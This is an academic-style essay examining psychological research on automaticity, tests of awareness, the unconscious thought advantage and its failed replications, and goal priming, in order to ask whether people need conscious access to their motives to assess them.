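Bargh and Chartrand, in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* (1999), call a process "conscious" only if people are aware of it, start it on purpose, put effort into it and can stop it. A process that lacks any of these features is "not conscious". They say psychologists never agreed on a single form of automatic process, and describe two quite different ones. Practised skills become effortless but still begin with an intention. "Preconscious" processes, such as the early analysis of sights and sounds, need no intention,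 and people often don't notice them at all.

This makes "not conscious" a very wide category. Bargh and Chartrand argue that such processes, operating outside awareness, determine most of everyday life. But some of their evidence is about how little effortful self-control people can manage in a day. People could do most things without effort and still know nearly all the time what they were trying to do.

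Three familiar activities show how the features separate:

| | Driving home | Reading the word in the Stroop task | Skilled typing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aware? | Of the destination, but not of most steering movements | Yes | Of the text, but not of most keystrokes |
| Intended? | The trip is, but a particular turn may not be | No | Yes |
| Efficient? | Yes, on a quiet road | Largely | Yes |
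| Controllable? | Yes | Only partly | Yes |

In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the ink color. The word slows them down because they read it even though they are trying not to. The reading is unintended and hard to control, but people are aware of the word. They also have some control, since Newell and Shanks point out that several ways of changing how people direct their attention reduce the slowdown.

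A typist is in nearly the opposite position. She means to type the sentence and can stop halfway through a word, but she knows little about how she does it. Kristy Snyder, Gordon Logan and colleagues reported in 2014 that skilled typists could place only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly on a blank keyboard.

Driving is the most complicated case. Nautilus' *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* mentions that people often arrive home with no memory of the drive. But they may have noticed the road at the time and forgotten it afterwards. In a reply to Newell and Shanks, Javier Bernacer and colleagues classify skills like driving as non-conscious but controlled, because conscious control returns as soon as something unexpected happens. Yet a driver who meant to stop at the chemist may find that she has taken her usual route home instead. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on slips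 of this kind and found that habitual responses become active regardless of the person's goals.

This finding matters for hidden motives. If the employee is still at her desk at eight on a Tuesday, she may be there only because she always is at that hour, and not because of an unnoticed wish for admiration. Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, follow a definition of habits as goal-directed behaviours that surroundings can trigger. On that definition, she would still be pursuing a goal by staying. Wood and colleagues argue that habits do not depend on implicit goals. If they are right, some apparent cases of unconscious goal pursuit involve no current motive to assess.

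### The case against two types of thinking

In a 2006 conceptual analysis, Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer argued that researchers should test each feature of automaticity separately, because none implies the others and most come in degrees. On their account, someone controls a process, roughly, when her goal of starting, changing or stopping it has that effect, so starting something on purpose is one kind of control. The account doesn't require her to be thinking about the goal at the time, so "controlled" does not mean the same as "conscious".

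This way of thinking mainly challenges the theory that there are two types of thought, one fast, intuitive and effortless, the other slow, deliberate and effortful. Güss and Powell (2026) still count it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued against it on the grounds that nobody had shown that the features go together. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways. A strict two-type theory allows only two of these, all four features present or all four absent, and the Stroop reader and the typist fit neither.

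Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* that the attack targeted assumptions current theorists had already rejected. One of those theorists, Jonathan Evans, had made this point in his 2014 reply to Newell and Shanks. He argued that the slow type is distinct because it uses working memory and can reason about hypothetical situations. He added that most of the other features are only typical of one type or the other, and that both types have conscious and unconscious aspects.

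This seems a fair defence of the narrower theory. But on Evans's view, researchers can't infer that a person was unaware of her motive from the fact that her thinking was of the fast type. They have to test for unawareness directly.

### What exactly goes unnoticed

Suppose a photograph of last year's prize-winner hangs beside the office lift, and walking past it strengthens an employee's wish to be admired. That evening she stays to polish a report. She might be unaware of the trigger, if she never noticed the photograph, or of the goal, if she doesn't realise that she wants to be admired. She might also be unaware of the process by which her brain turned the wish into a decision to stay. Or she might be unaware of the trigger's influence, if she saw the photograph and could describe it but doesn't know it affected her.

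Only unawareness of the goal always means she lacks access to her motive. If she missed the photograph, she may still know that she is staying to impress people, and can ask herself whether that is a good reason. Unawareness of the process matters even less. Nobody can observe how their own brain reaches a decision, so if assessing a motive required this, nobody could assess their motives.

Unawareness of influence is harder to classify. Erik Helzer and David Dunning told people which of two options most of their peers preferred, asked them to choose one, and then asked what they would have chosen if their peers had preferred the other. People consistently underestimated how much difference this would have made. Such a person may be fully aware of her reasons and even of her wish to fit in. The people in the police chief experiment, by contrast, were unaware of both the influence and their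 motive, because a preference for men consists in being swayed by a candidate's sex.

Research papers can blur these distinctions. Papies and Aarts use "automatic" to mean that people are unaware of the triggers and processes guiding their behaviour. This definition doesn't require them to be unaware of their goal. In one of their examples, overweight shoppers bought fewer unhealthy snacks after receiving a flyer with words about dieting, and the effect was no different for those who thought about the flyer more. Papies and Aarts take this to suggest that the flyer influenced shoppers without their awareness. Even if it did, the shoppers could read the flyer, and many presumably knew they wanted to lose weight.

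### How researchers test for awareness

A prime is a stimulus meant to influence what someone does next. Subliminal primes appear so briefly, usually with a masking pattern before or after them, that people are not supposed to see them. Ran Hassin and colleagues showed an Israeli flag for 16 milliseconds before asking questions about politics. People see visible primes but are not supposed to notice their purpose. In Bargh's best-known experiment, people read sentences containing words related to old age and then walked more slowly down a corridor. Since they had read the words, they could have been unaware only of the idea the words activated or of its influence.

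According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), large preregistered studies have failed to replicate such effects. Bargh's team's check for awareness is still instructive because many others used the same method. In a funnelled debriefing, the experimenter starts with general questions, such as what the study was about, and moves to specific ones, such as whether the person noticed any connection with age. Only 1 of 19 people showed any awareness. Newell and Shanks object that only the last question was relevant and that Bargh's team did not report the answers of primed and unprimed people separately. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues later showed people pictures of an athletic, an Arabic, a handicapped and an elderly person, and asked which category the words might have suggested. On this forced-choice test, primed people showed more awareness than unprimed people.

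Researchers usually test awareness of a subliminal prime with a forced-choice question about the stimulus itself. Hassin's team showed participants the masked images again and asked whether each was a flag or a scrambled flag. Participants did no better than chance. But a cautious person who partly sees a flag may answer "scrambled". Matthew Finkbeiner and Max Coltheart recommend showing both images side by side and asking which one had just appeared, which discourages this bias.

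People may also stop trying when a test seems hopeless. When Michael Pratte and Jeffrey Rouder mixed easy images with barely visible ones, people identified more of the barely visible ones. Finkbeiner addressed this problem by flashing one of two words in red or green and asking people to point to what they had seen among the four possible combinations. They got the colour right more than 90% of the time, so they were clearly still trying, but they got the word right only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

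Researchers can also ask people what they experienced. Yes-or-no answers are crude, so Morten Overgaard and colleagues used a scale running from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear experience" to "clear experience". Ratings on this scale match people's accuracy better than yes-or-no answers do, including in blindsight. So some blindsight patients who say they see nothing may see a little.

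When the requirement is access, a forced-choice test can overestimate awareness, since correct guesses like a blindsight patient's don't amount to access. Subjective reports can underestimate it, because people withhold reports when they are unsure. A claim of unawareness is most convincing when people both report nothing and guess at chance.

### Newell and Shanks's criteria, and the replies

Newell and Shanks ask four things of a test of awareness:

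- Reliability: nothing should affect people's answers that does not affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
- Relevance: the questions should concern only information that matters to the behaviour.
- Immediacy: researchers should ask during the task, if this doesn't disturb it, or as soon afterwards as possible.
- Sensitivity: people should have the best possible chance of retrieving what they know, for example by seeing the same cues again.

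Newell and Shanks illustrate relevance with an experiment from the 1970s in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, but explained the choice by its quality and denied that position had played any part. Newell and Shanks suggest that people went from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, they were judging quality, and position mattered only because it set the order. Their denial would not show that position had influenced them unconsciously.

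The philosopher Louise Antony asks why, in that case, nobody mentioned this rule. She answers that identical stockings give people no good reason to prefer one pair, so asking them for a reason encourages them to make one up. It doesn't follow that people are equally bad at finding a reason when they have one. Her point applies to the employee, who does have a motive to find.

Adam Hahn and Bertram Gawronski come closest to testing whether people have access to something like a motive. Psychologists measure "implicit" attitudes by how quickly people respond when they have to pair, say, a social group with pleasant or unpleasant words. The results correlate only weakly with the attitudes people state, at about 0.2, and many researchers took this to mean that implicit attitudes are unconscious. Hahn and Gawronski asked people to predict their own results. The predictions correlated with the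 results at more than 0.5 on average, with a median of around 0.65. In their view, earlier researchers had asked people which reactions they endorsed rather than which ones they had. If that is right, people can often tell that they have a reaction they reject, which they would need to know in order to evaluate it.

Other replies question the criteria. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues warn that asking about awareness during a task may push people into a conscious strategy they wouldn't otherwise use. They prefer to look for differences in how people perform. In their experiments, people learned by trial and error which of two keys to press for green squares that differed slightly in brightness or hue. The researchers then tested them on a much wider range of brightness or hue. People who could say what distinguished the squares did better as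 the squares became more extreme. People who couldn't say did best on squares a little beyond the training examples and worse on more extreme ones, as pigeons do. McLaren and colleagues admit that their awareness test would fail the sensitivity criterion, but it is hard to see why the two groups would differ like this if both were following the same conscious rule. This is good evidence that people can learn to use a cue they can't name, although it doesn't concern goals.

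Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers point out that knowing something afterwards does not show that one was conscious of it at the time. Experts who can't describe how they weigh evidence can often pick out their own strategy from a list. Newell and Shanks count this as conscious knowledge, but the list may have reminded the experts of a strategy they had used unconsciously. The objection is a good one, because if the employee recognised her motive only when a friend described it, that would not show it had been on her mind as she worked. Ogilvie and Carruthers suggest prompting people at irregular intervals to report what is on their minds.

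The most general complaint is about the burden of proof. Ran Hassin and Maxim Milyavsky imagine a species that takes unconscious decisions for granted and demands equally strict proof that consciousness plays any part. Its scientists would conclude from similar evidence that conscious influences are limited and narrow. The complaint is fair up to a point, and it is another reason why failures to find unconscious revision of motives only weakly support the access requirement.

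There is, however, a practical reason to be stricter about claims of unawareness. Researchers usually support these claims by failing to find awareness, and a bad test makes that failure more likely. Uhlmann discusses this difficulty in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*. A careless awareness test can also make an ordinary finding look striking, and Sher and Winkielman (2014) say that research on unconscious influence has its own perverse incentives.

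### How a noisy test creates an unconscious effect

Bad tests of awareness are especially misleading when researchers use them to select people. Suppose a researcher flashes a word to 200 people and measures how much it speeds up their response to a related word. Half of them can partly see the flashed word and would pick it correctly from two options 60% of the time. It speeds them up by 20 milliseconds on average. The other half see nothing and guess correctly 50% of the time, and the word has no effect on them, so there is no unconscious effect. Within each half, the measured effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds.

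The researcher gives everyone a forced-choice test of 20 trials and keeps as "unaware" those who get no more than 10 right. By luck, about 24 of the 100 people who partly see the word will score that low, along with about 59 of the 100 who see nothing. The average effect in the "unaware" group is then

(24 × 20 + 59 × 0) / 83 ≈ 5.8 milliseconds

The standard error, which measures how much such an average would vary by chance, is about 2.4 milliseconds. The effect is about 2.4 standard errors above zero, which passes the usual significance threshold of roughly 2. The researcher would report that people were influenced by a word they could not see, even though it influenced only those who had partly seen it.

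A longer test reduces the error:

| Trials in the awareness test | Partly see the word but count as "unaware" | See nothing and count as "unaware" | Apparent unconscious effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 24 | 59 | 5.8 ms |
| 40 | 13 | 56 | 3.8 ms |
| 200 | fewer than 1 | 53 | about 0.1 ms |

Shanks described this problem in 2017 as a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for extreme scores to score closer to their true level next time. In the example, the 83 people would get about 53% right on a fresh test, not 50%. Researchers can check for the error by selecting people on one set of trials and measuring their awareness on another, but this may take an impractical number of trials when people see very little. Finkbeiner and Coltheart calculate that with 21 people whose true accuracy is 52%, a researcher would need about 570 trials to keep the risk of mistaking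 it for guessing below 5%, and about 2,300 if their true accuracy is 51%. Finkbeiner and Coltheart recommend a statistical model by Rouder and colleagues that makes it harder to claim unawareness from small samples.

The same error can arise in studies that don't flash words, whenever researchers drop the few people who mention the hypothesis in a debriefing and treat everyone else as unaware. It is harder to correct in these studies because asking someone whether they are trying to be admired makes them think about it, so a researcher can't repeat the question two hundred times, as she can when asking which word has just appeared.

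## Unconscious thought: choosing after distraction

Levy's argument for the access requirement depends on the claim that people can compare a content with a wide range of their beliefs and values only if the brain broadcasts it. The Amsterdam psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis thinks, almost to the contrary, that conscious thinking is narrower than unconscious thinking, and that someone who has to compare many things at once does best to turn to something else for a while and let unconscious processes compare them. If he is right, Levy loses his main reason for thinking that people need access to a motive to assess it.

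### Capacity and weighting

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, define unconscious thought as task-relevant thinking that occurs while conscious attention is elsewhere. In their example, someone can't decide between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday and turns her attention to other things. A day later, the thought that she will go to Tuscany pops into her head. That thought is conscious, but the theory is about the process that led to it.

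Two of the theory's six principles matter most here. The capacity principle is that consciousness can handle very little at once, so people who think hard about a complicated choice consider only some of the relevant facts. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren cite estimates that consciousness processes between 10 and 60 bits per second, while the whole human system processes about 11.2 million. They warn against taking these numbers too literally. A bigger problem is that about 10 million of those bits belong to vision, and a large capacity for seeing doesn't show that the brain has any to spare for comparing options. Dijksterhuis had raised this worry himself in *Think Different* (2004), noting that some very powerful computers only sort mail.

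The weighting principle is that unconscious thought gives each consideration roughly the weight it deserves, while conscious thought tends to distort the weights. Relying on a few facts can work well if they are the right ones. Emergency doctors, for instance, diagnose chest pain best when they look at four cues and ignore the rest. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren think conscious deliberators usually pick the wrong facts. They cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which some people analysed and wrote down their reasons before rating things like jams or college courses. These people rated less accurately than people who simply gave a rating.

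The two principles together amount to a claim about a particular calculation. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, describe it as the standard recipe for a good choice:

value of an option = sum of (weight of each feature × the option's score on that feature)

A buyer might give fuel economy a weight of 5, boot space 2 and cup holders 1, and score each feature +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. An economical car with a small boot and no cup holders gets 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. A car that uses a lot of fuel but has a big boot and cup holders gets −5 + 2 + 1 = −2. With three features, this is easy to do in your head. According to the theory, people can't do it consciously with 48 facts about four cars, but their unconscious thinking reaches roughly the same answer as the formula.

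### The original experiments

In the standard experiment, a student reads 48 sentences on a screen, one at a time for a few seconds each. The sentences describe twelve features of each of four fictitious cars, the Hatsdun, Kaiwa, Dasuka and Nabusi, as in "the Nabusi has good mileage". The best car has nine good features, two others have six, and the worst has three. The experimenter asks the student to form an impression of each car, then tells her she will have to give her opinion later. For the next three minutes she either thinks about the cars or does word-search puzzles. Then she picks a car. Psychologists speak of an unconscious thought advantage when people pick the best car more often after the puzzles than after thinking.

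Some experiments add a third group who choose immediately after reading. If distracted people choose better than deliberators, deliberation may simply have done harm. To show that unconscious thought helps, an experiment must find that distracted people also choose better than those who had no time to think, consciously or unconsciously. Dijksterhuis included such a group in 2004 for this reason.

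In Dijksterhuis's first experiment, 63 students rated flats in Amsterdam. The best flat had eight good features out of twelve and the worst had four. Only the students who had spent three minutes on a memory task rated the best flat clearly above the worst. In the second experiment, 59% of distracted people chose the best flat, compared with 47% of deliberators and 36% of those who chose immediately. Of the distracted people, 56% said they had relied on an overall impression rather than one or two features, compared with 27% of deliberators. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren take this as support for the capacity principle, but distracted people may also report an overall impression because they have forgotten the details.

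These groups were small. The sample sizes for the comparison between deliberation and distraction come from a list that Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) compiled for *On making the right choice*:

| Experiment | Deliberated | Distracted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004, flats (ratings) | 17 | 22 | Distracted people separated best from worst more clearly |
| 2004, flats (choice) | 30 | 30 | 47% against 59% chose the best |
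| 2004, roommates (ratings) | 46 | 51 | Distracted people did better |
| 2006, cars (choice) | 20 | 20 | Deliberators did no better than guessing; distracted people did better |
| 2006, cars (ratings) | 15 | 15 | Distracted people did better |

With 30 people in a group, the gap between 47% and 59% is only three or four students. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, point out that Dijksterhuis reported no test of this gap and that it could not have been statistically significant. He did report a significant difference between 59% and 36%, but they object that his test statistic of 3.13 was below the usual threshold of 3.84. The 2006 results, published in *Science*, were much more striking, since people who had thought about the cars for four minutes chose no better than chance. The BBC passed on the advice to sleep on big decisions.

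### Meeting the favourable conditions

By 2012 other researchers had tried many times to replicate the result. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn counted 55 experiments in 30 publications. Participants did better after distraction in 25 of them and after deliberation in 4. The other 26 found no significant difference.

Supporters of the theory thought the failed experiments had used the wrong conditions. In 2011 Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues pooled 92 published and unpublished studies and found an average advantage of about 0.22 standard deviations. The advantage was larger when the choice was complex, when people knew they would have to choose and when they were trying to form an overall impression. Showing pictures, presenting all the facts about one option together and quickly, keeping the interval short, and using word searches as the distraction instead of anagrams or a memory task also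 helped. Some of these conditions follow from the theory, but it is hard to see why it would predict a larger advantage with word searches than with anagrams, and anyone who checks enough details of method will find a few that seem to matter by chance. The first experiment of 2004 did not meet all of these conditions either, since the facts about the flats came in random order and the distraction was a memory task.

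Nieuwenstein and van Rijn ran an experiment that did meet them, with 48 students who each chose once after deliberating and once after a word search. Students picked the best option 52% of the time after deliberation and 62.5% of the time after distraction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In three smaller experiments, they tried tiring people out first and making the choice more complex. The only significant difference they found favoured deliberation, and it occurred with the more complex choice, where the theory predicts an advantage for distraction.

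They also noticed that among 26 earlier experiments with four options and twelve features, seven had found the advantage, and in six of those seven the deliberators had done no better than guessing. Of the 19 that found no advantage, only one had deliberators who did so badly. We should expect some of this pattern, because a small study can produce a significant difference when its deliberators happen to do badly. Still, the published advantage depended heavily on deliberators failing at a task that similar students usually manage.

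Nieuwenstein and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 399 first-year students in Amsterdam, again under the favourable conditions. Students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after distraction, not a significant difference. In the earlier experiments, men had seemed to do better after deliberation and women after distraction, but this pattern disappeared in the larger sample.

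A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to find one. To say how far the data favoured "no effect", the team calculated a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no advantage / probability of the data if there is one

The second probability depends on how big the advantage is supposed to be. The team took its size from six experiments by supporters of the theory, in which 62% of distracted people and 31% of deliberators chose the best option. They turned this into a curve showing how plausible each effect size was, and updated the curve with their own results. They used only each student's first choice, so that they were comparing separate groups, as the earlier studies had. Of the deliberators, 55.6% picked the best option, compared with 55.2% of the distracted students. The curve's height at zero rose by a factor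 of 7.83, which is the Bayes factor in favour of no advantage.

Someone who had put the chance of such an advantage at 50% should now put it at about 11%, and someone who had put it at 90% should now put it at about 53%.

The factor of 7.83 is evidence against an advantage as large as supporters had reported. Nieuwenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it would be lower against a smaller advantage. Judging by their test of all the choices together, the data fit anything from about 3 percentage points in favour of deliberation to about 11 in favour of distraction. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would raise 58% to roughly 65%, and a gain of 7 points is well inside that range. So the experiment makes a doubling of good choices very unlikely, but it can't exclude a slight benefit.

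### Pooling the results

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 effects from studies that used complex choices of this kind, including their own. Twelve showed a significant advantage for distraction and four for deliberation. The average effect was 0.15 in favour of distraction (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.26).

They suspected publication bias because of how the results were spread. When each study's effect is plotted against its precision, large studies should lie close to the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides. Here, many small studies showed big advantages for distraction, but few showed equally big advantages for deliberation. The significant advantages for distraction all came from the less precise studies. The team used trim and fill, a procedure that assumes the scatter would be symmetrical if every study had been published, and adds mirror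 images of the studies without a counterpart. It added ten, and the average fell to 0.018, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

This correction is an educated guess about unpublished studies, and the evidence of asymmetry was fairly weak (p = 0.04). If there were no effect, about 3 of the 61 studies would be expected to reach significance by chance, but 16 did, some in each direction. Unpublished null results could explain this only if there were hundreds of them. It is more likely that some researchers analysed their data flexibly, as Nieuwenstein and colleagues also suggest, or that distraction and deliberation each help under conditions not yet identified.

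Results for medical decisions are similar. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) pooled experiments in which doctors, medical students or trainee psychologists diagnosed cases or estimated how long patients would live. The first such study had found better psychiatric diagnoses after a word puzzle, but the average effect across the experiments was 0.14, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.43. This null result is weak evidence against the effect, because the interval also includes the 0.22 that supporters had claimed. Distraction seemed to help novices a little and make experts slightly worse, whereas Dijksterhuis had suggested that experts benefit most from unconscious thought.

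Two positive results come from Ian Handley's group at Montana State University. In *Assessment of Unconscious Decision Aids Applied to Complex Patient-Centered Medical Decisions*, Manigault, Handley and Whillock (2015) asked 173 people online to imagine having a bacterial infection and to choose among four treatments by their side effects. The odds of choosing the best treatment were 2.25 times higher after three minutes of anagrams than with an immediate choice, and 2.39 times higher than after deliberation. Supporting the theory requires this kind of comparison, but the interval for the first figure starts at 1.05, barely above the value of 1 that would mean no difference. Also, 117 of the 290 people who began the study didn't finish it. If people who disliked anagrams gave up, those left in the distracted group may have been more persistent than those who chose immediately.

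In *Not Merely Experiential*, Garrison and Handley (2017) had 319 students read about three possible roommates. During pauses in the reading, some students solved anagrams, while others deliberated by answering questions about what they liked and disliked in each roommate. On a ten-point scale, the distracted students rated the best roommate 2.61 points above the worst, compared with 1.85 points for the deliberators. When the students had to choose one roommate, the difference was smaller and not significant, with 70.1% of the distracted students and 62.6% of the deliberators choosing the best. The experiment had no comparison group that chose without either task. The deliberators' task also resembled that of Wilson and Schooler's participants, who wrote out their reasons, so the result may show that listing likes and dislikes is unhelpful.

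### What people think about during the interval

The comparison assumes that deliberators spend the interval deliberating and that distracted people don't. In *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021) checked this in three experiments with 822 people. Participants read about four flats and then either thought about them for three minutes or did a memory task with letters. Afterwards, most of them estimated how they had divided their thoughts. The researchers also interrupted some people four times during the memory task to ask what they were thinking about, which comes close to the immediate questioning that Newell and Shanks recommend.

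Deliberators said they had spent only about half the time thinking about the flats. People doing the easier version of the memory task had thought about them for about 11% of the time, or some twenty seconds, which was more than expected. The flats also came to mind more often for people who still had to judge them than for people who did the same memory task after giving their ratings. An unfinished decision seems to keep drawing people's attention, and they can report the thoughts it prompts.

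Distraction worked better than deliberation in the first experiment, only among uninterrupted people in the second, and not at all in the third, which was the largest. Steindorf and colleagues report a small but significant effect of 0.15 across the three. However, their test appears to weight the experiments equally, even though the third had almost as many people in this comparison as the other two combined. A simple comparison of the averages they report for all 408 people would not be significant (p is about 0.13). The second experiment also included people who rated the flats straight after reading, and neither the distracted people nor the deliberators did significantly better than this group.

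### Making up one's mind while reading

Nieuwenstein and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why the two groups usually do equally well. People may pick a favourite while they are reading. Three minutes later, the distracted group would remember it, and the deliberators would have spent the time finding reasons for it.

The deliberation times fit this well. In the study with 399 students, half the students could stop deliberating whenever they were ready, and they took 23 seconds on average. Those who had to wait the full three minutes said they had needed 37 seconds. In both groups, students who took longer did not choose better. Vadillo and colleagues mention a study of family doctors whose median thinking time, with no time limit, was 7 seconds. These times are short for comparing 48 facts or working through a difficult diagnosis, but long enough to recall a judgment already made.

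If people decide while reading, they should also do well when they choose immediately afterwards. Calvillo and Penaloza tested this with cars, showing the facts in random order for two seconds each. In the original experiments, the "best" option was the one with the most good features. However, a buyer who cares mainly about fuel economy might reasonably reject a car that has a sunroof and cup holders but uses a lot of petrol. Calvillo and Penaloza therefore made one car at least as good as the others on every feature, so it was the best choice however a person weighted the features. People who rated the cars immediately put the best car 2.1 points above the worst, compared with 1.75 for those who deliberated and 1.45 for those who were distracted. These differences were well within chance, but unconscious thought theory predicts the reverse order.

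Dijksterhuis and Nordgren's own evidence also supports this view. To show that conscious thought jumps to conclusions, they cite research in which people hearing a legal case formed an early opinion and then interpreted later evidence to fit it, even after being warned not to. Future jurors did this twice as much as students. People very likely do the same with a list of cars, which may leave little for conscious or unconscious thought to decide once the list ends.

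If people update a favourite as they read, the last car they read about might have an advantage. In another of Calvillo and Penaloza's experiments, the position of the best car made some difference, but people chose it most often when it came third, not last. This counts against one simple version of the explanation, but people may still decide early and stick to their decision.

Garrison and Handley's second experiment is harder to explain as a judgment formed while reading. Students heard the rules of a logic puzzle about the order in which someone does six chores, and saw an example question about it. The experimenters told half the students that they would have to solve the puzzle later. The other half answered a trivial question about it, so that they would consider it finished. All the students then did a memory task for three minutes before answering the example question. Of those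 who had expected to solve the puzzle, 25% answered correctly, compared with 11.8% of the others. Nobody had a reason to solve the puzzle while hearing it, so expecting to solve it later seems to have made a difference during the memory task.

But there were six possible answers, so guessing would give about 17% correct. The 25% is not clearly above that, and the gap between the two distracted groups looks large partly because the other group did worse than guessing. Of the students who could work on the puzzle without distraction, 50% solved it. The two distracted groups did equally well on the memory task, which is some evidence that those expecting the question were not secretly working on the puzzle. However, Steindorf and colleagues' results suggest that people can do some conscious thinking about an unfinished problem during a task like this. With 17 correct answers against 8, the experiment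 is weak evidence, but it is worth repeating with many more people and with questions about their thoughts.

### Why a tie settles so little

A tie between the group that does puzzles and the group that deliberates could arise in three ways. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people in each group have the right favourite when they finish reading. If neither puzzles nor deliberation changes anyone's mind, both groups will score 60%. If unconscious thought and conscious thought each lead ten people to correct a mistake, both groups will score 70%. If each corrects ten people and misleads ten others, both groups will score 60%.

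Adding a group that chooses immediately would help test the second story, which predicts that this group would score 60% and the others 70%. It would not separate the first story from the third. A tie among all three groups would show that three minutes of distraction didn't improve choices among hypothetical cars, but not that people cannot deliberate unconsciously. Dijksterhuis's holidaymaker, by contrast, had a day to think about a real holiday.

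A better test would change people's priorities after they had read about the cars. The experimenter could tell them that they were moving to a mountain village, where handling would matter far more than boot space. Some would hear this before three minutes of puzzles and others after, and all would then have to choose within a few seconds. A favourite formed while reading would reflect the old priorities. If those who heard the news early chose better, they must have reweighed the cars during the puzzles, and the experimenter could question them during that time to check whether they had done so consciously. Until someone reliably finds such an effect, most of these results are better explained by people judging the cars as they read, which also explains the short thinking times and the good immediate choices.

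### Weighing cars and judging motives

If the large advantage had held up, it would have shown that unconscious processes can weigh many considerations at once, and Levy's claim about wide comparison would need serious revision. The access requirement would be less threatened, because the people in these experiments had consciously read every fact about the cars and knew they would have to choose one. According to earlier work that Calvillo and Penaloza describe, the advantage appears only when people know they will have to choose. Only the weighing would have been unconscious, and people can assess a motive without observing how their brains do the weighing.

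The experiments also take people's criteria as given. Dijksterhuis removed any features that people found extremely good or bad, then counted the good features to decide which flat was best. Other researchers asked people which features mattered to them and calculated the best option from their answers. Both methods test whether people add up a set of weights correctly, not whether they should have those weights.

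The employee who stays late to be admired might, when choosing a company car, give a lot of weight to how it will look in the office car park. After three minutes of word puzzles, she might combine this with running costs and boot space and choose exactly the car the formula recommends. On the scale of five capacities, she would have found a good means to her goals and perhaps settled a conflict between economy and appearance. But she would have done this without examining her wish for admiration, which helped determine her choice.

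Evidence of unconscious assessment would be that she cared less about how the car looked after a break because her wish for admiration fitted badly with her other values, even though she hadn't thought about that wish during the break. None of these experiments measured whether people's criteria changed during the interval. If it occurred to her while she was doing the puzzles that she only wanted the car to impress people, the case would be like the Tuscany example, except that the thought would be about a motive instead of a holiday. Unconscious processes might have brought the thought to mind, but from then on she would have access to the motive and could judge it consciously.

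## Goals set off without awareness

The people who chose cars after a word puzzle knew they had a choice to make. Research on goal priming makes the bolder claim that a goal can become active without the person knowing. In these studies, an experimenter shows people words or pictures meant to activate a goal without their noticing the influence. If this works outside the laboratory, the photograph of last year's prize-winner beside the lift could keep the employee at her desk until nine, even though she never decided to impress anyone.

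This involves three claims: the photograph affects what she does, it does so by activating a goal, and she is unaware of that goal. Only the third would show that people act on motives they have no access to, and it is the hardest to establish.

### From cue to effort

In *The Unconscious Will*, Custers and Aarts (2010) give an explicit account of how a cue could start someone pursuing a goal. On most theories, someone who takes up a goal thinks of an outcome, considers whether she can bring it about, and judges whether it is worth having. Most theorists assume that the last two steps require consciousness. Custers and Aarts think the brain can do both without it.

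On their account, the photograph activates a stored representation of an outcome, such as being admired. Because people have learned which actions produce which outcomes, activating the idea of an outcome prepares the actions that go with it. William James described this principle in 1890. For example, someone who thinks of drinking her coffee reaches for the cup without knowing which muscles she is using. The photograph also motivates the employee if being admired has felt good in the past. That feeling works as a reward signal, which makes the employee put in effort and keep going without consciously deciding to.

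In 2008, Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien tested the effects of an idea and a good feeling separately. They asked people to squeeze a handgrip when a start sign appeared. Beforehand, they flashed words about physical exertion too briefly for people to see, and for some participants they added visible positive words such as "good" or "nice". The exertion words made people start squeezing sooner, but only those who had also seen the positive words squeezed harder and for longer. The idea of exertion alone seemed to prepare people to act, and the good feeling seemed to make them put in more effort.

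In an earlier experiment, Custers and Aarts flashed words about socialising to teenagers and young adults before a test of computer mouse skills. They told participants that, if time remained after the test, they could enter a lottery for tickets to a student party. Those who received the socialising words worked faster, especially if they had strong positive associations with socialising. Participants were unlikely to have a habit of using a mouse quickly to get to parties, so their behaviour looks more flexible than a trained response to a cue.

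The brain's assessment of a goal's value, as Custers and Aarts describe it, falls short of what reflective agency requires, because the reward signal records only that an outcome has gone along with good feelings. The employee's history of enjoying praise would produce a strong signal whether or not admiration was a good reason to stay late. On the scale of five capacities, this mechanism would explain how she pursues a goal and perhaps how she finds a new means to it, but not how she could judge the goal itself. Custers and Aarts also say it is too early to call consciousness redundant in goal pursuit.

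### Telling a goal from an idea

People recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", and many laboratories have reproduced this effect. It does not show that the readers have acquired a goal. A cue might affect behaviour in a similarly simple way, by activating an idea that makes a related action more likely. Researchers call this the perception–behaviour link, and they need some way of distinguishing it from the pursuit of a goal.

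Researchers look for several signs that a goal, and not just an idea, has been activated. An activated idea should fade within minutes, whereas a goal should grow stronger until the person reaches it. Someone with a goal should persist despite obstacles and return to the task after an interruption. The effect should also depend on how much she values the outcome, and stop once she has achieved it.

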